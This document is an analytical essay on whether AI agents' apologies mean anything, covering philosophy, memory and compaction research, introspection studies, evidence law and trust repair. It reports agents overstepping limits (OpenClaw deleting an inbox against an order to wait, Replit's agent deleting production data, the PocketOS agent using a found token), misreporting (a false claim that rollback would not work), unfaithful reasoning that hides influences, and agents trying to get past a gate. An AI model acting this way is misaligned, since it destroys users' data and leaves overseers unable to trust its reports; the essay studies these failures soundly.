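*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives an example from October 2024, when someone opened a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by writing that an answer from the other day had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this was, and that the user's trust was important to it. It then asked what the topic had been. In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologised in response to an invented complaint that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. The post describes the reply as improv on whatever the user has just typed.

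These are single exchanges, and the Copilot one is more than two years old, so they provide little evidence of how often current models would do the same. An agent that has just deleted a mailbox also differs from a chatbot in a fresh conversation, because its input contains a record of the deletion. But the examples do show that a model can produce a convincing apology when no wrong has occurred.

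Detail in an apology doesn't help much either. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, its reply attributed this to "a subconscious bias on my part". People use that phrase about themselves, but Gemini had no obvious way of checking whether it was true. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. A model can write all three for the same mistake, so the choice between them reflects its training and prompting more than how serious the mistake was.

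### Playing a role

One way to understand such text is as the speech of a character. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed this in *Nature* in 2023, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A model can say it has thought of an object and answer every question consistently, but if the user regenerates the final reply several times, each version may name a different object because no object was chosen at the start. An agent's apology might likewise give a different explanation, or express a different degree of contrition, each time it was regenerated. On this view, the text may not amount to an apology to the person harmed, just as an actor who says sorry on stage has not apologised to the audience.

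Magnus and colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion that chatbots cannot assert anything, let alone apologise, because they have no beliefs or intentions. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, whom they quote, dispute the claim about beliefs, and think that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues answer that even a chatbot that could make assertions could not apologise, because it would also need social standing and first-person beliefs about itself. Someone who hears "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that they are angry themselves. Likewise, learning to write "I" from other people's sentences does not give a model a self to have beliefs about.

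The point about standing seems stronger than the point about the first person. A coding agent has to distinguish its own commands from the user's edits to keep working, and the harness labels them for it. This self-tracking is modest and perhaps nothing like self-awareness, but it is more than repeating the word "I". Standing is harder to establish from a log file, because it depends on whether other people can hold the speaker to what was said.

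Some philosophers think it is harmless to treat a chatbot's statements as assertions even if they strictly aren't. Fintan Mallory calls this a useful make-believe. Magnus and colleagues compare it to finding a patch of sky by looking up from Orion's belt, which works whether or not there is a hunter there. A user who treats a model's statement about train times as an assertion may learn when the train leaves. But a user who treats its apology as real, they say, usually learns only more of the fiction. The exception would be a chatbot that apologised more for graver errors and declined to apologise when it had made none, because its apologies would carry information about the world.

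### Apology as something a system does

The opposite view can start from that exception. Magnus and colleagues knew of no scholar who had defended the claim that chatbots can give authentic apologies, so nobody seems to have made the full case, but it isn't hard to put together. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, regret is roughly the state that is caused by recognising one's own error and leads one to repair the error and avoid repeating it. A system with such a state has regret in the sense that matters to the person harmed, whether or not it feels anything.

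*AI Apology* (2024), a research review, says that a system that apologises would have to detect an offence, recognise its own part in causing it, and use that knowledge to form an apology. Parts of this are already routine in software work. An agent changes some code, runs the tests, finds that its change broke one, reports this, reverses the change and adds a check for next time. A programmer who got all that from a junior colleague would be unlikely to complain that the colleague showed no sadness. Smith's point that victims want different things from an apology applies here, since many people who have lost data mainly want it back.

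This argument is serious, but it supports much less than most agents' apologies suggest. *AI Apology* itself separates skill with apologetic language from a system's own ability to apologise. In one study it covers, language models labelling the parts of apologies in English text too often picked out the right keywords in irrelevant contexts. Skill with the words is also different from the ability to detect an offence. Magnus and colleagues point out that a chatbot's doing better after apologising doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to do better.

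The functional reading requires the error to cause both the apology and the correction. The Copilot example fails because the model could not have detected any error. Yue's agent comes closer because it wrote that it had saved a new rule to memory, although on this view the correction comes from the saved rule and the words "I'm sorry" add little. A vendor could build a system that fully met this standard. Its apology would resemble a good incident report with a repair attached, which many users would prefer to contrition, but Tomas would still have no one to hold to it.

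### Companies apologise without feeling anything

In 2015, executives of a Mitsubishi company apologised to James Murphy, an American whom the company had forced to work in its copper mines as a prisoner during the Second World War. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, uses the case to test whether corporations can belong to the moral community in their own right. Few people think a mining company has feelings. If its apology can still be worth making, a model's apology can't fail merely because the model has no feelings.

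Cohen argues in *Corporate Apologies* that an act can be an apology without having every feature that apologies have in other cases. Helmreich thinks that a human being can hardly take the apologetic stance without feeling, but suggests in a footnote that countries and corporations may be different. Smith (2009), in *Issues Specific to Collective Apologies*, quotes the sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis, who holds that the main purpose of a collective apology is to put things on the public record and that sorrow has little to do with it.

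Wringe is less comfortable with leaving feeling out, because people also want to distinguish sincere corporate apologies from insincere ones. He mentions, as one option, a functionalist account of corporate emotions, which Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have explored. The functional case for models uses the same reasoning, so anyone who accepts it for companies needs some other reason to reject it for software.

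A company can back its apology in ways that a model cannot. It has a procedure for making decisions, so it can decide to apologise and authorise someone to speak for it. It owns property that it can use to deliver what it offers. It will normally still exist next year, with the power to change its products, and a court can enforce its obligations. A model has none of these, and nobody authorised Yue's agent to make commitments on anyone's behalf.

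Companies often waste these advantages. Smith says most people assume that companies apologise to protect profits. Political apologies can be just as self-serving. In 2013 a leaked memo showed the governing party in British Columbia planning apologies for historical wrongs as "quick wins" with ethnic voters. But the people who had been promised an apology could read the memo, say what they thought of it, and demand compensation. Victims can still pursue an organisation that apologises cynically.

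A company might try to apologise for its agent, as a parent does for a child. Wringe thinks that one party can sometimes apologise for another, most plausibly when the two are closely related and the wrongdoer's own agency is impaired. Smith's stricter standard doesn't allow apology by proxy. A vendor doesn't really need to apologise on its agent's behalf, because it has its own decisions to apologise for. The changes Replit announced were commitments it could keep and customers could check, whether or not its response to Lemkin was a full apology.

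A vendor could also adopt its agent's apologies as its own, as it does with letters from its complaints department. It would have to say so openly and state what it would restore or pay for when the agent admitted a fault.

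## Does an apology change what the agent does next?

When Yue's agent wrote "It won't happen again", the harness added the sentence to the session record, and nothing else changed automatically. Any lasting effect depends on what happens to that text or what someone does because of it.

| Where a trace could remain | What remains | How long | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The full apology | Until compaction or the end of the session | The user and the vendor's harness |
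| Summary after compaction | Whatever the summary keeps | Until the next compaction or the end of the session | The vendor, which designs the compaction |
| Memory file | A rule, if the agent or the user writes one | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user, and usually the agent too |
| Permissions | Nothing, unless someone changes a setting | Until someone changes it back | The user, the vendor or the hosting company |
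| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Nothing | Not applicable | The developer |

### During the same session

An apology probably makes another unapproved deletion less likely, at least for a while. The model's admission that deleting without approval was wrong is still in the context window when it writes its next command. In the human writing that models learn from, people who have just apologised don't usually repeat the offence right away.

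*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how a neutral challenge, such as "can you double-check that?", affected an agent's next answer in two-turn conversations. Answers that broke a rule often changed to comply, while compliant answers stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time. The exception was one model, GLM, whose violations persisted. An agent usually apologises only after a challenge, so some of the improvement a user sees after an apology may come from the user's complaint, which is also in the context window.

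An agent can also admit an error without fixing it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) had 12 models continue simulated tasks from the same saved point, just after an agent had made a mistake such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. On customer-service errors with a known fix, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, told the user about the error in 61% of runs but corrected it in none, despite receiving a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Some models made further changes to the damaged record, for example by enabling roaming on the same line again. With the same help, the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 13 of the 18 errors, so the gap between admitting and fixing depends heavily on the model.

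A record of a failure can make a repeat more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six very small models a choice of four commands, one of which would fail. Before the attempt, the models gave that command a probability of 0.06. Once the context contained the failed command and its error message, the probability rose to 0.54, mostly because the models tended to copy text already in the context. Adding an instruction not to repeat the command didn't help. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, so the numbers probably don't apply to those agents. But they are a reason not to assume that an agent will avoid repeating a mistake just because its context includes a record of it.

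### After compaction

In a long session, the harness eventually compacts the older part of the conversation, including the apology, into a summary. When *Lost in Context Compaction* ran its version of Yue's case 100 times, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the order to wait.

When the researchers also repeated the order in the user's first message after compaction, unauthorised deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. A fresh order from the user is a stronger reminder than an old apology, so an apology that survived compaction would be unlikely to do better.

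On a software-building task with three rules against cheating, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. An apology usually restates the rule the agent broke. Repetition makes a summary more likely to keep a rule, so a session with an apology may preserve that rule slightly better than one without.

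### In a new session

A new session without stored notes contains no trace of the apology. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested the practical effect of this with chatbots rather than agents. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for messages that justified the digital abuse of women. The models refused most of the 3,200 requests but complied with 196. When the researchers objected within the same conversation, the models acknowledged the harm every time.

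The researchers then sent the same 196 prompts in new sessions. Claude complied again with 52 of its 54 and ChatGPT with 137 of its 142. A week later, Claude complied with all 54 and ChatGPT with 140. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may refuse more of these requests in the first place. But the acknowledgement could not carry over to the new sessions, and the same would be true of a newer model.

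A good explanation of an error doesn't necessarily predict better performance elsewhere. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three handwritten answers to their writers' ages and were then told the correct matches. The model whose explanations most often cited its own stereotyping (68 of 114) was also the least accurate in its other sessions. Three short texts are too few to generalise from, but a user who reads a perceptive apology could easily expect the model to be more accurate.

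### The rule in OpenClaw's memory

Yue's agent apologised and, according to The Daily Star, also told her that it had saved an approval rule to its memory. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports only that the agent said it *would* add one. Yue could have checked whether the rule was there by opening the memory file, but no published account reports whether she did.

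If the rule was there, it was a real change, because a later session would start with different text. An apology alone can't do that. The wording was also sensible. *Decision Context* (2026), which examines how to store lessons for agents, found that agents follow directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. "Get approval, then execute" is a directive, while "I was wrong to delete your emails" is a description.

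But the rule is the same kind of text as the instruction that failed. It is more likely to reach the model, because the harness loads it at the start of each session, but the model may still not follow it. Intelligibberish's blog post *Meta's AI Alignment Director Told Her Agent to Stop. It Didn't* asked what would happen when compaction removed the new rule too. Compaction doesn't change the file on disk that holds the rule, so the rule would return in the next session. Within a long session, the rule would remain if the harness kept sending it separately, but it could be lost if it became part of the conversation that the harness summarises.

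Research on coding agents gives some idea of how often such rules work, because many software projects keep a file of instructions that agents load in the same way. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,053 of these instructions with changes that agents had made to real projects. Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every case the researchers checked and 37.3% in none. These figures are rough, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes and some of the automated checks were faulty, but the split remained when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence. A user who sees an agent obey several rules therefore can't conclude much about whether it will obey another.

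The wording of a rule also affects how often an agent follows it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested one simple rule about code comments, written in four styles. Depending on the style, Claude Opus 5 followed it in 64% to 78% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. An agent that writes its own memory rule also chooses the wording, and most users will never compare that wording with an alternative.

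Agents may be especially unlikely to follow rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI contributions. When a rule required the agent to refuse the work or hand it to a person, compliance was 0% for every agent without help. Agents more often followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. The samples were small, and the agents opened the relevant file in only 3.5% of runs, whereas OpenClaw loads its memory automatically. Even so, compliance with the rule to hand work to a person stayed at 0% in every condition, and Yue's rule also requires the agent to stop and wait for a person.

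The closest test of Yue's situation is *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which collected cases where people had corrected a coding agent and checked whether six models respected similar preferences in later tasks.

| What the agent had in the later task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the preferences | 31.6% |
| A memory store that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
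| All the rules written out in its context | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks while it worked | 70.1% |

Written rules clearly helped, but the agents still broke almost half of them. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then broke the rule. The rules covered preferences such as style and tidying up, so the figures may not apply to deleting emails, but they do show that an agent can store a correction without acting on it.

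An agent's memory can also be wrong. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), two personal agents kept notes on conversations in which the user never answered their proposals. Of the unanswered proposals that reached memory, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user. This error is especially serious when an agent is required to get approval before acting, because an unanswered "Shall I delete these?" could appear in a later session as something the user had agreed to.

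A stored rule can also cause harm by applying too widely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents with a one-page rules file in which two rules conflicted on the test tasks. Three agents did what the task asked. Codex followed the other rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Yue's agent might likewise start asking for approval before archiving a single newsletter.

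### Permissions

An agent that could delete mail before it apologised can still delete mail afterwards, unless a person changes the settings.

Dhuri's experiment also placed a gate, which contained no model, between the agents and a simulated online service to block forbidden requests. Agents tried to get past it in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every request. Attempts were too rare to show whether the file reduced them. Dhuri had also switched off the agents' normal permission prompts, so the study doesn't measure how a standard product would behave. But the gate didn't depend on how any model interpreted a rule, which is the main reason to prefer a gate for actions that are hard to reverse.

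A removed permission protects only the route it covers, and would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from using the token it found.

### The model's weights

Writing an apology doesn't change the model's weights. Lyu and colleagues point out that commercial services don't update a model's weights in response to criticism in a conversation. A developer may later train a new model on some conversations, but the user can't control what that model learns from them, which might be to check before deleting or only to write better apologies.

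Developers can also train a model to report its own errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 short examples in which a model answers a factual question and then reports honestly whether its answer was true. Half of the initial answers were correct and half were false, so the examples teach the model to admit errors but don't obviously teach it to make fewer.

Such training may also reduce violations, for instance because a model that will have to report a breach becomes less likely to commit one. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence suggests that how often a model admits failure can vary separately from how well it performs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34% and 49%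 of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. A vendor therefore can't cite a model's greater candor as proof that it is more careful. Because the researchers never rewarded admissions, the experiment doesn't settle what would happen if they had.

### An invented example: 600 risky tasks

Suppose an agent does 600 tasks a month in which it should ask for approval, and it fails to ask in 0.5% of them. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a month without a breach is 0.995^600, or about 5%. An apology at the end of one month leaves the next month's chance at 5%, because the new sessions don't include the apology.

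Suppose the agent also writes a memory note, which the harness loads 90% of the time. When the harness loads the note, the breach rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The average rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.14%.

| What changes after the first breach | Breach rate per task | Expected breaches a month | Chance of a month without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology alone | 0.5% | 3 | About 5% |
| Apology and memory note | 0.14% | 0.84 | About 43% |
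| Permission removed | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The note prevents more than two thirds of the breaches, but the user should still expect at least one in most months. Loading the note every time would raise the chance of a month without a breach only to about 55%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would have to break the rule no more than about once in 11,700 tasks.

Assuming that the note cuts violations by four fifths is also generous. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, writing the rules into the context reduced violations by about a third. If the note did no better than that, the chance of a clean month would be about 12%. Real breaches probably cluster, because the same situation tends to produce the same mistake, so there would be more clean months than calculated and some much worse ones.

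Removing the permission makes this breach impossible, but the agent then can't carry out approved deletions either. The user has to do those by hand or use a harness that requires a click before each deletion. For a mailbox with a thirty-day trash folder, some people will reasonably decide that the note is enough. Relying on the note alone would be a poor choice for a company's only database.

### What would count as a commitment

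IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that the agent had "promised" Yue that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is worth relying on only if something constrains the agent's future behaviour. A reasonable test is whether someone who can be held accountable has made a change that the agent cannot undo.

OpenClaw's memory rule fails both parts. The agent wrote the rule in a file it can presumably rewrite, and if it breaks the rule, Yue can only complain to the agent. OpenClaw's approval setting would be better, but it is stored on the Mac mini, where an agent with enough access might be able to change it. Limiting the agent's access at the mail provider would be safer, if the agent has no login that lets it restore that access.

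The second part of the test matters because people can reverse any of these changes. Replit and Railway could undo the fixes they announced, but their customers could then demand an explanation. Those customers would have a stronger claim if the companies had written the fixes into their contracts.

The same applies to Maya and Tomas. If Maya removes the agent's permission to delete and tells Tomas so, she has made a commitment that he can hold her to, even if the agent never apologises.

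## Is the agent's account of its failure good evidence?

An agent's apology usually comes with an account of what went wrong. Investigators, insurers and courts may want to use that account even if the apology doesn't commit anyone to anything. Two of the best-known examples show why they should check the account first.

Since Yue's question had just restated her order to wait, OpenClaw's "Yes, I remember" is no evidence of whether the order had survived compaction.

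Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. The feature covers "any database changes", according to what appears to be Replit's own description, quoted in The Stack. The agent's claim that it had "panicked" is harder to test. Gizmodo reports that the agent had called itself "lazy and deceptive" earlier in the same project. People give reasons like these for their own failures, but an engineer can't tell from them what to fix.

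### How a model answers "why did you do that?"

When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model writes an explanation that fits the session record. The record normally shows what the agent did, so the explanation can be detailed and partly right. But a different model that issued none of the commands could read the same record and write an equally fluent explanation of them.

A model might also be able to draw on its own internal activity. As it processes text, it computes activations, large sets of numbers that determine what it writes next. The activations behind an earlier command remain available only while the text that produced them is in the context window. Compaction replaces that text with a summary, and the model then computes new activations from the summary. Even a model with perfect insight into its own workings couldn't report how it had processed the removed text.

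### Do stated reasons match the real causes?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is honest, researchers plant a cause for the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which some prompts contained worked examples where the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it.

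Newer models trained to reason at length do better but still leave a lot out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 received hints about the answer. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the influence in their reasoning as little as 25% of the time.

In the same paper, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Keyword matching is crude, and the models were open-weight, so the gap may be different in commercial agents. But an apology is part of the visible answer, so the reasoning text is worth asking for if the vendor has kept it.

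*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. In the paper's tests, a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" precedes the question, and the researchers look only at cases where the model switches to the professor's answer. They point out that a model may also mention a hint while checking its answer, even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. Counting mentions can therefore make a model look more or less faithful than it is. The tested models were small, with three to eight billion parameters.

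Other researchers edit the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rephrasing it, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps probably weren't producing the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, this work suggests that faithfulness depends on the task and the form of the reasoning as well as on the model. If so, a vendor can't establish once and for all that its model's explanations are accurate.

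These studies all examine reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An explanation that an agent writes after the damage is probably less reliable, because it could not have influenced the decision it describes.

### Can models observe their own workings?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that a concept produces, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. With the injection at the right place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In these cases, the models reported the injection before it had affected their output, so they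 were not inferring it from what they had already written.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent whether it meant to delete something. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. The experiment also shows that a model can claim to have intended a word that someone else put there.

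Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models often add details about their experience that nobody can verify. The two most capable models did best, and both are now more than a year old, so current models may be better at this.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such experiments show introspection. They re-examined one test in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. In a second test, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. A model may therefore detect that something is unusual without being able to identify what it is or where it occurred.

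*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) answers part of this objection. When the researchers changed a model's hidden states but kept the visible text the same, the model's reports changed, so the model could not have got the information by reading the text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports mixed evidence on models' knowledge of themselves. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

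These results suggest that a model's self-reports carry some information about simple internal states. Explaining why an agent deleted a company's database is much harder, because the decision may depend on a long record and several rounds of commands. People's accounts of their own decisions need checking too. The same survey cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

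Most of what an agent can reliably report about its failure is already in its logs, whereas a human witness can usually add things that nobody wrote down.

### What an investigator can use instead

An agent's account is still useful as a list of claims to check. In the three incidents, most of what the agents wrote could be checked against records.

| The agent's claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
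| OpenClaw remembered the order to wait | The exact text the harness sent to the model before the first deletion |
| Replit's agent "panicked" when queries came back empty | The log of those queries, and reruns in which they return data |
| A rollback would not work | Replit's documentation, or a trial on a copy |
| The PocketOS agent assumed that it was deleting only test data | Any reasoning the model wrote before the command |
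| OpenClaw had saved a new rule | The memory file |

The action log shows what the agent did, and the prompts show what information the model received, including any summary that replaced earlier messages. Access records show which password or token the agent used. The hosting company's records are especially useful because the agent normally can't edit them and the user doesn't control them. At PocketOS, Railway could confirm the deletion without relying on anything the agent had written.

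None of these records shows why the model chose a particular command, but reruns can help. An investigator restores the saved input in a sealed copy of the system, runs the agent many times, then changes one thing and repeats the runs. Suppose Yue's agent deletes emails in 40 of 100 reruns when the summary omits her order, and in 2 of 100 when the summary includes it. The missing order would then explain most of the risk, although the agent still waited in 60 of the 100 runs without it.

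Rare failures take many more reruns to reproduce. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 0.5% of runs, the mistake has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 100 reruns (0.995^100). The investigator also needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn, and the original settings. A user who expects a dispute should therefore save the session files and ask the vendor and hosting company to preserve theirs before asking the agent for an explanation.

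### Hearsay

The rule against hearsay is the usual obstacle to using a second-hand account in an American court. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. If a neighbour told Tomas that Maya never checks her agent's work, Tomas generally couldn't repeat this in court as proof, because Maya's lawyer couldn't cross-examine the neighbour.

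The federal definition of hearsay, which appears in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, covers only "a person's" assertions. An AI agent is not a person, so its account probably isn't hearsay. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reaches the same conclusion on the ground that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Oddly, the hearsay rule may therefore exclude a neighbour's remark but not the agent's, even though the agent's may be less reliable. Someone could question the agent further, but it might simply produce more text to fit the questions.

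Courts developed this approach for much simpler machines. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case, a federal court in Tennessee admitted a computer-generated report on wind conditions over a hearsay objection, relying on an appeal court's decision about fax logs. *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, an internetcases article about the case, argues that a chatbot's text may be different if it repackages what a person typed. If Yue offered the agent's "Yes, I remember" to prove that she had given the order, the other side could reply that the agent was only repeating her own claim.

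An agent's words can be evidence even if they aren't true. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback and lost his data as a result, he would have offered the statement to show what the agent told him. The hearsay rule doesn't restrict that use, even when the speaker is a person.

Some scholars want to change the rules. Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that courts force machine output into categories that don't fit it and give juries too little help in assessing it. Jeffrey Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so the hearsay exceptions would determine which of them a court could admit. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin worries that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

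Bellin thinks the framework suits AI surprisingly well, but the Haub Advocacy Blog points out that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. One exception admits statements people make under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that they have had no time to invent anything. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, but that statement gives a court no comparable reason to trust the agent's account.

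English civil courts can admit the agent's account more easily, since the Civil Evidence Act 1995 prevents them from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay. Most courts in the European Union have no general hearsay rule in civil cases. In both places, the parties would mainly argue about how much weight the account deserves.

### Is the agent's confession an admission by its supplier?

Under *Rule 801*, a party can't use the hearsay rule to keep out its own statements when an opponent offers them as evidence. This also applies to statements the party adopted or authorised a person to make, and to statements its agent or employee made about a matter within the scope of the job. Lawyers often call these admissions.

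An AI agent's confession does not fit this list well. The software is not an employee or an agent in the legal sense, and a vendor is unlikely to have authorised it to concede fault. A company could more plausibly adopt the confession by publicly endorsing it, but the company's own statement would usually be better evidence. Masad's confirmation that Replit's agent had deleted production data is much stronger evidence against Replit than the agent's confession, because a chief executive can speak for the company and probably had access to its records.

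No reported ruling appears to have treated a model's apology as an admission by its supplier. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that courts in Germany and Canada have held businesses to what their chatbots told customers. Those cases concerned misleading information, not confessions after a failure.

The closest dispute is the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini, when questioned, admitted that its makers had designed it to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, which means the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

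The Delaware Superior Court judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) refused to dismiss the claim and described the dispute as "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026). But at this stage a court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the refusal doesn't establish that Gemini's answer is good evidence of Google's intentions. In its defence, Google has also argued that Starbuck's own questions elicited some of the statements (Mind Matters, 2025), which is also a good reason to distrust the supposed admission. A chatbot has no obvious way of knowing what executives intended, and it can repeat what a leading question suggests.

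### Proposed Rule 707

American courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, and proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply similar requirements when a party offers AI output without an expert. Under the May 2026 draft, that party would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

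The rule is not in force. The judiciary published an earlier version for comment in August 2025, and in May 2026 the Advisory Committee redrafted it but recommended no action for now. According to Proskauer, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

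One reason for the hesitation is that there have been few cases. A witness whose testimony was published by U.S. Courts (2026) said they had found no case as of January 2026 in which a party had tried to introduce generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Supporters of the rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

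Rule 707 might not cover all of an agent's account. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. "I deleted the database" resembles an ordinary witness's report of an event, while "compaction removed the instruction" is a technical diagnosis and more likely to fall under the rule. If the rule applied, a party relying on the diagnosis would have to show that the model reached it by a reliable method, which would be difficult given the current evidence about models' introspection.

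### Laws that protect apologies

Many legislatures have passed laws that let people apologise without admitting liability. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology does not "of itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty". The section doesn't specify who must make the apology, so a vendor could argue that it covers one from a model. The protection would add little, however, because it doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the apology as evidence, and it doesn't mention claims for breach of contract or for a defective product.

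Scotland's Apologies (Scotland) Act 2016 goes further and makes an apology inadmissible as evidence of liability in most civil cases. But it defines an apology as a statement "by or on behalf of a person". To get this protection, a vendor would have to argue that its agent had apologised on its behalf, which would make it harder to deny that the agent's other statements were also made on its behalf.

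California's Evidence Code section 1160 protects only expressions of sympathy about someone's pain, suffering or death in an accident, made to that person or their family. It does not protect statements of fault. The accident must cause injury or death, so the section doesn't cover a deleted mailbox. If an agent's mistake injured someone, the section might protect "I'm sorry you were hurt", but not "I gave you the wrong dose".

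## How do people respond when a machine says sorry?

An agent's apology can affect its user even if it is poor evidence. Yue, Lemkin and Crane each had to decide how much to trust an agent again after it confessed. Researchers study such decisions by having a robot or chatbot make a mistake in front of volunteers and then respond in one of several ways. They call this response trust repair and usually judge it by asking the volunteers how much they trust the machine.

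### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) gave 100 people a job in a virtual warehouse. A robot fetched ten boxes and the participant checked each serial number. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Depending on the group, it then apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promised to do better, explained that the serial number was wrong, or denied making a mistake. In a control group it stayed silent. How well the messages worked depended on how participants already felt about working with robots, especially after the second error. Those feelings mattered most for promises.

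In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested the four responses again, with 240 participants according to the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). After three mistakes, no response had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Denials did worst throughout, while apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well. Those three restored participants' belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

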